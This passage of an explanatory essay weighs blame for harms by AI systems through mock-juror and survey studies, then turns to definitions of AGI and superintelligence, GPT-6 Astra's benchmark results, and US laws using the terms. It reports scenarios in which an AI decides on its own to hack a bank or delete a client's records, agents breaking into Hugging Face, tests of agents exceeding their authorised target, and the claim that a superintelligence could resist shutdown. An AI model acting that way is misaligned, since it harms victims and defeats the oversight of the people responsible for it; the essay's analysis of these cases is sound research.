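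Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable. This would help when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, because blaming the victim reduces the award itself. In 23 of the 97 answers, only the victim received more blame.

### Near the cut-off

A sympathetic juror who knows that the state has a cut-off for the victim's share of fault could lower that share to save the claim. To test for this, the researchers asked participants to divide the fault a third time while a calculator showed what each division meant in dollars. One in three participants learned rules with no cut-off, and the rest learned one of four rules with a cut-off.

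Few answers crossed a cut-off, either under those rules (10 of 258) or in the group without them (3 of 131). Nine of the ten that crossed under the rules moved in the victim's favour. With the four rules pooled, the chance of a result that favours the victim rose by 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a clear effect.

These numbers may understate how often people cross a cut-off, because many participants started far from one. For the rule that bars victims at 50% fault, only 27 of the 69 answers began with the victim between 50% and 70%, and three of those 27 then moved below 50%. One participant in the data-loss case cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons both times. The change raised the most the victim could recover from nothing to $51,000. Another participant raised the victim's fault from 33% to 50%, which barred the claim.

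None of the participants who crossed a cut-off mentioned the money. Several offered a new argument about the facts, and some gave no explanation. So asking jurors for their reasons may not reveal whether the cut-off influenced them. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the blame in states where doing so would bar the claim. Best and Donohue could not randomly assign juries to different rules, so other differences between the states may explain the result.

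A better reason to distrust cut-offs is that participants in the experiment ranked the parties more consistently than they divided the fault between them. When they thought one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave it at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. When they thought two parties were alike in these respects, they gave them shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. Their shares were too imprecise for a rule under which one percentage point can decide the outcome.

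Unlike real jurors, who hear evidence and argue with one another, these participants worked alone from a one-paragraph story and were invited to blame the AI first.

### How blame changes when the AI makes the decision

The mock jurors' shares had to add up to 100%, so blaming one party more meant blaming another less. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, avoided this by asking people to rate each party separately from 0 to 100. They ran five online experiments in the UK and the US, one with 50 people and the others with about 160 each. In every version, somebody hacked accounts at an invented bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. What varied was who chose to do it. The average blame ratings were:

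| What participants read | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | – |
| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| The AI sets its own goal and decides to hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| The AI orders the user to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | – |
| The AI tells the user to make money, and the user decides to hack | 94 | 26 | – |
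| The user orders the hack, and the developer had known of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asks for money, and the developer had not tested enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Ratings of who caused the losses followed much the same pattern. Blame depended mainly on who had decided to hack. When the AI chose the method, letting it choose the goal as well made no difference. In that version the user had told it only about his political ambitions and his need for funds, but his blame rating was still 49. Krook would clear a user who tells an agent to make lots of money, but most people evidently would still assign him some blame.

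People also blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. The user received a blame rating of 87 for ordering the hack, compared with 57 for the AI. The ratings rose to 94 for the user and 74 for the AI when each decided on the hack alone. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI systems as less autonomous than humans. Their participants may also have felt, like most philosophers, that an AI cannot fully deserve blame.

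Earlier studies found mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite some in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, but also one in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. The ratings above come from one story about one crime, so the pattern could be different for a chatbot's bad advice or a deleted database.

### What adding a developer does

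People blamed the developer even when the AI system acted on its own, contrary to what Matthias's gap would suggest. When the AI chose to hack and the developer had skimped on safety tests, the developer got the highest blame rating of the three, at 82. Its rating was almost as high when it had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks and had released it anyway.

Mentioning the developer also seemed to reduce the user's blame. In the version where he only asked for money, it fell from 50 to 36. The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Carro and Lagnado argue that adding a human to the story mainly changes how people judge the other humans. A careless developer makes the user look more like someone let down by a product, but the AI still chose to commit a crime.

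The evidence for this is weak. The drop in the user's blame only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and his rating did not fall significantly more than the AI's. The two versions were also tested in separate experiments, whose participants differed in average age by almost nine years. The version with the developer added that the user had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. That should have raised his blame, so the developer's effect may be larger than it looks.

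Another of the experiments suggests a different explanation. It had no developer, but it described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell to 28, a bigger drop than adding a developer had produced, and the components got 70 and 79. People may blame the user less when the story names more candidates, human or not, even though they rate each one separately and don't have to divide a fixed total. If so, a company could reduce the blame it receives by describing its supply chain in more detail.

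### Who experts think should prevent harm

Experts also put developers near the top when asked a different question, namely who is responsible for addressing risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible) for each of 24 risks, such as cyberattacks and false information.

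Experts gave developers of general-purpose models median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies the same ratings for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI usually got 2 to 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert warned that giving the public responsibility "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

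These ratings are about who should prevent harm, which is close to what Hart called role-responsibility, and do not show who is to blame once harm has happened. A regulator might deserve a 5 for its duty to prevent cyberattacks but no blame for a particular attack. Saeri and colleagues do not fully separate the two, because their definition of responsibility combines an actor's obligation and capability with how far it causes or contributes to the harm. The AI system itself was not among the seven actors, so the survey cannot show whether experts would have given it any responsibility.

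### Crumple zones and outsourcing

Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which is close in meaning to "liability sink", describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. The Uber safety driver is an example. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined "moral outsourcing" for a tendency to blame technology instead of the people who make or use it. Her example is people who are angry at machines for taking jobs when employers chose to install the machines.

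The company may escape blame whether the blame falls on a person, as one term describes, or on a machine, as the other does. The mock-juror study suggests that a juror may first blame the machine, then shift some of that blame to the user after learning that the law does not allow machines to be blamed.

The experiments only partly support the crumple zone idea. Even by the stricter measure, some of the AI's blame shifted to the user in 16 of 95 answers, but it also shifted to the victim in 13, and Elish's term doesn't cover victims. In Carro and Lagnado's story, a user who had only asked for money got less blame than either the AI or the developer. Neither study is an ideal test, because these users were customers, while Elish is concerned with operators whose job is to supervise a machine. A 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues is a closer test. As Nguyen and colleagues describe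 it, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers had made mistakes.

Evidence on outsourcing is also mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo, which found that people who see a mind in an AI system blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between seeing a mind in AI and blaming it, but they asked whether participants saw a mind in the AI systems they use in daily life, not in the ones in the stories.

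### Whether the word "rogue" shifts blame

Company statements and headlines about "rogue" AI often present the system as the one that acted. This wording may draw blame away from the company, since "rogue" suggests that the system has escaped its owner's control. Neither the mock-juror study nor Carro and Lagnado's experiments tested whether it does.

Carro and Lagnado used the phrase "rogue AI system" in one story, in which the AI orders the user to hack the bank. The AI's blame rating was 57 in that story and 26 when it told the user to make money. This comparison can't show whether the word "rogue" affected blame, because ordering a crime is worse than telling someone to make money.

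Wording may still have affected their results. Participants read that the AI that chose to hack "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", and that the user who ordered a hack was "malicious". Those phrases describe the facts the experiment meant to vary, but they also imply who is to blame. A neutral account of the same events might have produced smaller differences. The story with two components shows that how an AI system is described can matter, though it also gave participants new information about how the system worked.

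A proper test of whether calling an AI "rogue" shifts blame away from a company would keep the facts fixed and change only the wording. Half the participants could read that a rogue AI agent deleted a customer's records, and the other half that a company's software deleted them while running with the company's login. If participants blamed the company less in the "rogue" version, the wording would have partly excused it by suggesting that the AI acted on its own, a defense that AB 316 bars in court.

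### What these judgements can show

Common opinion has some authority in law. Carro and Lagnado point out that courts often rely on common sense to decide what counts as a cause, and in the US ordinary people apply it as jurors. These results should therefore matter a great deal to a software firm deciding whether to settle with the lettings agency, and they could help legislators predict how juries will apply a new rule.

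These findings are much weaker evidence about who deserves blame. A third of the mock jurors blamed the AI system, but that does not make it a moral agent, and neither would a larger share. Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap because people went on blaming humans. But Matthias argued that blaming them would be unfair, and people can blame someone unfairly. Besides, both developers in the experiment had been careless, and almost everyone agrees that careless developers can deserve blame. A better test would measure whether people blame a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution. If they did, that might only show how much people want a culprit, as Danaher's retribution gap would predict.

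Experiments like these are more useful for finding mistakes. The user who asked for money did the same thing whether the story described the AI as one system or as two components, yet his blame rating fell from 50 to 28. If the change in description caused that drop, at least one of the two ratings must be wrong, because the number of parts in the AI doesn't affect how much blame he deserves. The same goes for a juror who assigns more fault to the victim after learning that an AI system cannot be sued, because whether the system can be sued doesn't affect how careful the victim was.

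## Whether AGI and superintelligence can be defined precisely

Calling a system "AGI" or a "superintelligence" may also affect whom people hold responsible for what it does. Some may expect AGI to bear responsibility that present systems cannot, and a developer might claim that no one can foresee what a superintelligence will do. We can't assess either claim without knowing which systems the terms cover.

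### What precision requires

Here, a definition is precise if two people with the same evidence about a system would reach the same verdict on it. It must specify which properties count, a threshold and a test. The British driving test has all three, so people have little room to argue about who has passed, even if they disagree about who is a good driver. An examiner watches how a candidate steers, observes and reacts, and the candidate passes with no serious faults and no more than 15 minor ones.

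A definition can fail because it is vague or ambiguous. "Tall" is vague because it has many borderline cases, even though everyone agrees that a man of two metres is tall. "Bank" is ambiguous because it has several meanings. Choosing a cut-off resolves vagueness, though the choice may be a little arbitrary. It doesn't resolve ambiguity, because people first have to agree on what they are measuring.

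"AGI" has both problems, and the ambiguity is the more serious one. An article on Mondaq separates four meanings: reasoning, acting in the world, having inner experience, and behaving morally and socially. Its author thinks current AI has reached only the first. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes a similar split among researchers. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet first. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about everything a language model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

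Some of the confusion about AGI and superintelligence comes from conflating how many things a system can do with how well it does them. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and little else, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

### Measuring AI against people

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements, broad capability and enough autonomy to work without a human directing every action. Both requirements are sensible, but the threshold is unclear because "most" could be measured in hours, jobs or wages.

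Suppose desk work takes up 40% of a country's working hours and earns 60% of its wages. If AGI must outperform people at more than half of all work, a system that does so at all desk work and no physical work is AGI when work is measured by wages, but not when it is measured by hours. If the system then makes desk work very cheap, that work may shrink to 30% of wages, and the same system would no longer be AGI by the wage measure.

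In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with several levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes these levels. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The team rates narrow systems separately, with the Go program AlphaGo as a narrow Virtuoso. General systems of around 2024 had reached only the lowest level, "Emerging".

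The percentiles are an improvement, but someone still has to choose the tasks. One evaluator's list of 100 tasks might include a lot of writing and programming, and a system might match the median skilled adult on 70 of them. Another evaluator might include more tasks that require remembering a client for months, and the same system might manage only 45. It would be Competent on the first list but not on the second, though neither evaluator made a mistake. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise the related objection that the framework treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels instead.

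Data is also scarce. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, acknowledges that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without those comparisons, nobody can say which percentile a system has reached.

The usual starting point for defining superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which tentatively defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest" are vague, and Bostrom offers no test. His definition also leaves open whether such an intellect would be conscious, so someone who agrees with Sparrow that responsibility requires the capacity to suffer could not conclude that a system can be responsible just because it is superintelligent.

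### An exact definition that nobody can compute

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to define intelligence for any agent, human or not. Informally, it is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess.
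- E contains every environment whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward it gives never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

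An invented example with two agents and only three environments shows how the formula works. One agent plays perfect chess but does little else, and the other learns simple things fairly well.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Small maze | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.05 |
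| Universal intelligence | | | 0.038 | 0.213 |

The learner scores more than five times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would have very low universal intelligence because it could do nothing else.

They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. By this principle, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should give 10 as the next number, even though a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

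The formula is exact, but no one can calculate its value. To find K, we would need to know that no shorter program describes the environment. We can't generally rule one out, because some of the shorter candidates may run forever and no method can identify all the ones that do. Legg and Hutter call this the definition's main drawback. Legg and Veness therefore worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and said that turning the measure into a practical test is "not straightforward".

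K also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, chess would have a weight of 0.5, and the specialist in the example would win by 0.54 to 0.24. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages changes K by only a small constant. But a difference of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, so even a small constant may matter. The formula also ranks agents without setting a threshold, so somebody would have to choose the score at which an agent becomes AGI or a superintelligence.

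### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition of AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

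| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

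Both models scored zero for memory storage, which is the most informative result. They contained a great deal of knowledge but could not keep learning from experience the way a new employee does in her first week.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds 2025) objects to weighting the ten abilities equally. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn 9 points even if it could retain nothing from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Different weights would change GPT-5's total, which would be 51% if memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally.

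However, the weights don't affect which systems count as AGI, because a system with full marks on everything scores 100% under any weighting. They only affect how close a system seems to be. The 100% threshold is more questionable. A system that could not keep time to music but did everything else perfectly would fall just short of it, and few people would think this mattered to the system's dangers or to anyone's responsibility.

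Two testers could also disagree about a score, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task but not a fixed set of questions. This lets testers use the best material available at the time and stops developers from training a model on the answers, but it makes results harder to compare. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave physical skills and specialised economic know-how out of the score, so a system at 100% might still be unable to do most paid work.

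Anyone can make a definition more precise by choosing a numerical threshold. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each of its levels, including one for "Self-Improving AI" that requires measured improvement on at least seven consecutive days. Two people with the same measurements could agree on whether a system met this condition. But the seven-day threshold is arbitrary, since a system that improved for only six days could be just as dangerous.

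### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

Much of the argument since has been about ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026) designed them so that a player must explore and work out the goal without instructions. The puzzles don't require language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports two results for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

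With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, Astra's best score was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

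The standard harness score is better for comparing models, and Astra's 62.7% there was still far above the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The adapter score is a better guide to what a customer could build, since the adapter uses features open to any developer who pays for OpenAI's service. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general-purpose settings of this kind fair but rules out software designed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

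A definition of AGI needs to specify whether it applies to a model or to a finished product, because the two can perform very differently. The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. If solving ARC-AGI-3 made something AGI, an application builder could turn another company's model into AGI by writing software around it. In the record-deletion case, that builder would be the software firm, and the model developer might never find out.

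ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Closed puzzles can't establish that, so ARC Prize does not treat its benchmark as a test for AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, agrees that the puzzles prove too little. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which he wrote on launch day and labelled very tentative, he called the model impressive but said the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. His concern about robustness fits his 2022 definition of AGI, which requires reliability comparable to a human's (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of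 AI research*, 2025). Brockman could accept everything Marcus observed and still be right under a definition that doesn't require reliability.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims to have achieved AGI depend on redefining the term, which originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments. They are right that a high benchmark score falls short of that. But the history of the term can't settle the dispute, because Musser finds that AI met some of the older definitions of AGI several years ago.

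OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of work, and there is little evidence that Astra meets that definition. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of performance on economically valuable tasks. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on another firm's version of the test, which covers 44 occupations. Astra also scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business tasks. These results don't prove that Astra fails the definition, since a comparison with another model doesn't show how Astra compares with people.

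| Definition | Is Astra covered? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Comparisons with workers across most of the economy, and an agreed meaning of "most" |
| DeepMind's levels | Probably above "Emerging", but how far is unclear | Percentiles on an agreed list of tasks |
| Universal intelligence | No answer is possible | A score that someone could compute, and a threshold |
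| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Unlikely to reach 100%, though their published scores stop at GPT-5 | New tests, especially of long-term memory |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Almost certainly not | Very little, since Astra is far from the border |

The last row shows that a vague definition can still give a clear answer. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a field of research, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system that fits this description clearly doesn't greatly exceed people in virtually everything, even if the exact meaning of "greatly exceeds" is unsettled.

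### What the definition does to a forecast

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived will also disagree about when to expect it. The following median forecasts all predate Astra's launch. The first two come from Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, and the third from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

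| What has to arrive | Who made the forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters, as of July 2026 | August 2028 |
| The "first general AI system" | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, as of July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | A panel of experts, in April and May 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

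The two Metaculus questions give the best evidence of how a definition affects forecasts, because the same website ran both and similar numbers of people answered them. The question with the later forecast date has a much harder standard, which includes the ability to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The harder standard seems to make the forecast date about four years later.

Attributing the remaining 18 years to the third definition would be a mistake, because the two groups of forecasters also differ. The experts were a selected panel, while anyone can join Metaculus, and people who choose to forecast AI may expect it to arrive sooner. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

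The condition in the third forecast also matters. The experts' median probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 was 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. So the date by which the experts thought AGI more likely than not would be later than 2050. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.)

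A company or legislator can therefore cite 2050 to sound calm or 2028 to sound urgent without misquoting anyone. The forecasts would be much more useful to someone deciding on safeguards if they gave dates for particular abilities.

### Whether the vagueness serves companies

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term's lack of a clear meaning helps the people who sell the idea. They call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and also "a means to avoid accountability". If AGI will cure diseases and fix the climate, the faults of today's products seem minor, and rules that might delay it seem irresponsible. They say such promises helped motivate the ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

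Brockman's remarks fit this description fairly well. No test could contradict his claim that it's "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era has begun. When reporters asked if OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", Siegler reports. The launch materials made no formal claim either, according to Business Standard. OpenAI thus got the publicity without making a claim it could be held to. Earlier in 2026, Brockman had told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there", as quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Unlike GPT-5's 57%, this figure isn't based on a scale.

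Companies can also choose their own threshold for AGI. According to R&D World, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AGI had already been achieved, but he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

The charge is weaker as an account of motives. Academics with nothing to sell disagree about AGI just as much, and Goertzel and others were using the idea long before it attracted much money. Some executives also play the word down. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Sam Altman complained days before Astra's launch that AGI was very poorly defined and at best "an irrelevant marketing term". Still, Hanna and Bender note that OpenAI and Microsoft settled on $100 billion in profit when they needed a definition for an agreement. This suggests that companies can define AGI precisely when their own money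 depends on it.

A defender of the term "AGI" can reply that many useful concepts lack sharp borders. Reynolds suggests thinking of general intelligence as a cluster of abilities rather than a checklist. On such a view, a concept can pick out something real even if no single ability is decisive and some cases are unclear. Courts apply the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence cases every day, though it is at least as vague as "AGI".

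This is a good reply to the complaint about vagueness, but it doesn't help with ambiguity. The comparison with negligence is also incomplete, because nobody has the authority to settle disputes about "AGI". When people disagree about reasonable care, a judge or jury decides, and earlier decisions guide later ones. If a company declares that AGI has arrived and a critic denies it, neither has to accept anyone's ruling.

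### Risk claims without the two words

The defender's better reply is that people can state most claims about risk without using either word. They can instead say what a system can do, who can use it and what harm might follow. A claim that can be restated this way doesn't depend on how the words are defined.

Claims about a model's hacking ability don't depend on how AGI is defined, and a bank should be equally worried about that ability whether or not the model is AGI. OpenAI says that Astra is the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. Business Standard explains this threshold as the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and build working exploits against well-defended systems largely by itself. In testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser.

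Claims about how often agents exceed their instructions can also be checked without defining AGI, unlike claims about "the AGI era". After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a different test might produce a less favourable result, but anyone with access to the models could try to check these figures.

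Anyone who claims that "AGI will put most people out of work" has to specify which work, at what cost and with how much supervision, because under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition a system could be AGI and still lack the know-how for most jobs. The charter's definition, by contrast, comes close to making the claim true by definition, so it provides no evidence that such a system will exist.

The best-known claim about superintelligence is that people could lose control of it. Stated without the word, the claim is that a system far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, with aims that conflict with theirs, could stop them from switching it off. This claim doesn't need a precise threshold for superintelligence, because the system it describes is well past any plausible one. But the claim is conditional. It doesn't show when or whether anyone will build such a system, or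 that the system's aims would conflict with people's, and each of these needs its own evidence. The claim "Superintelligence will arrive by 2030" can't be restated without the word until the speaker chooses a definition.

Not having reached AGI is also a poor reason for a company to delay serious precautions. About seven weeks before Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using abilities that OpenAI was testing for at the time.

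Responsibility will not pass to AI systems merely because they become AGI or superintelligent. A more precise definition of either term would not change this, because none of these definitions measures what responsibility requires. The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score do not include acting on one's own moral judgements, which List requires. The closest is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, but an agent could work out that the lettings agency wants to keep its files and delete them anyway. A system might meet List's conditions one day, but somebody would have to test for that directly.

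Calling a system "AGI" or "superintelligence" does not help a developer argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, because foreseeability depends on what the developer knew, or should have known, about that particular system.

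## What happens when laws and contracts use the terms AGI and superintelligence

When a law or contract uses the term "AGI" or "superintelligence", somebody has to decide whether the term covers a particular system, even if people still disagree about what it means. Money or a prison sentence may depend on that decision.

In September 2026 American politicians disagreed about policy on "superintelligence" and also used the word in two incompatible ways. President Trump made it the government's name for all AI, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and Casar replied that superintelligence could kill countless people.

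### An order that covers spam filters

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Trump's reason is that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

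Section 3(a) of the order, which Hindustan Times reproduces in full, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. According to an analysis on Mondaq, that definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives people have defined.

An email spam filter fits this definition. Somebody gave it the objective of catching junk, it predicts whether a message is junk, and its prediction determines where the message goes. GPT-6 Astra fits too, because the definition sets no minimum level of ability. A system that had replaced its human-defined objectives with its own might not fit, although people who worry about superintelligence usually mean that kind of system.

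The order has little immediate effect on companies. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and sets no penalties. State laws keep their own wording, so AB 316 still applies to "artificial intelligence" as California defines it.

Trump has gone further in public, posting on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that the SEC would probably need formal rulemaking to bind companies, which could challenge the rule as compelled speech.

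The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". He had to advise whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing definition of AI, and which statutes Congress would need to amend. No proposal appears to have become public by 1 December 2026. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the proposal to the president but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

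The new definition is hard to write because it has to reflect the capabilities described in section 1 of the order. That section praises AI because it can "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity", and a court has no way to measure either ability.

If Kratsios instead limits the term to the most capable systems, and Congress replaces the old definition with his, some existing rules could stop applying to simpler ones. Mondaq points out that federal contract requirements, reporting obligations and grant programmes rely on the old definition. For example, under the narrower definition, an agency that had to report every AI tool it uses could leave out a simple program that predicts which benefit claims are fraudulent, even though people could still lose their benefits because of the program's mistakes.

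### A ban with prison terms

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which means forcing a company to dissolve and cancelling its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

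The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, described the systems to be banned differently when they announced the bill and when they introduced it. The first version below comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published with the announcement. The second comes from their press release on introducing the bill, which Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Under each version, a system would be illegal if it met either of two tests.

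| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so | "Exceeds" human cognitive performance across "most domains" |
| Danger | Could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

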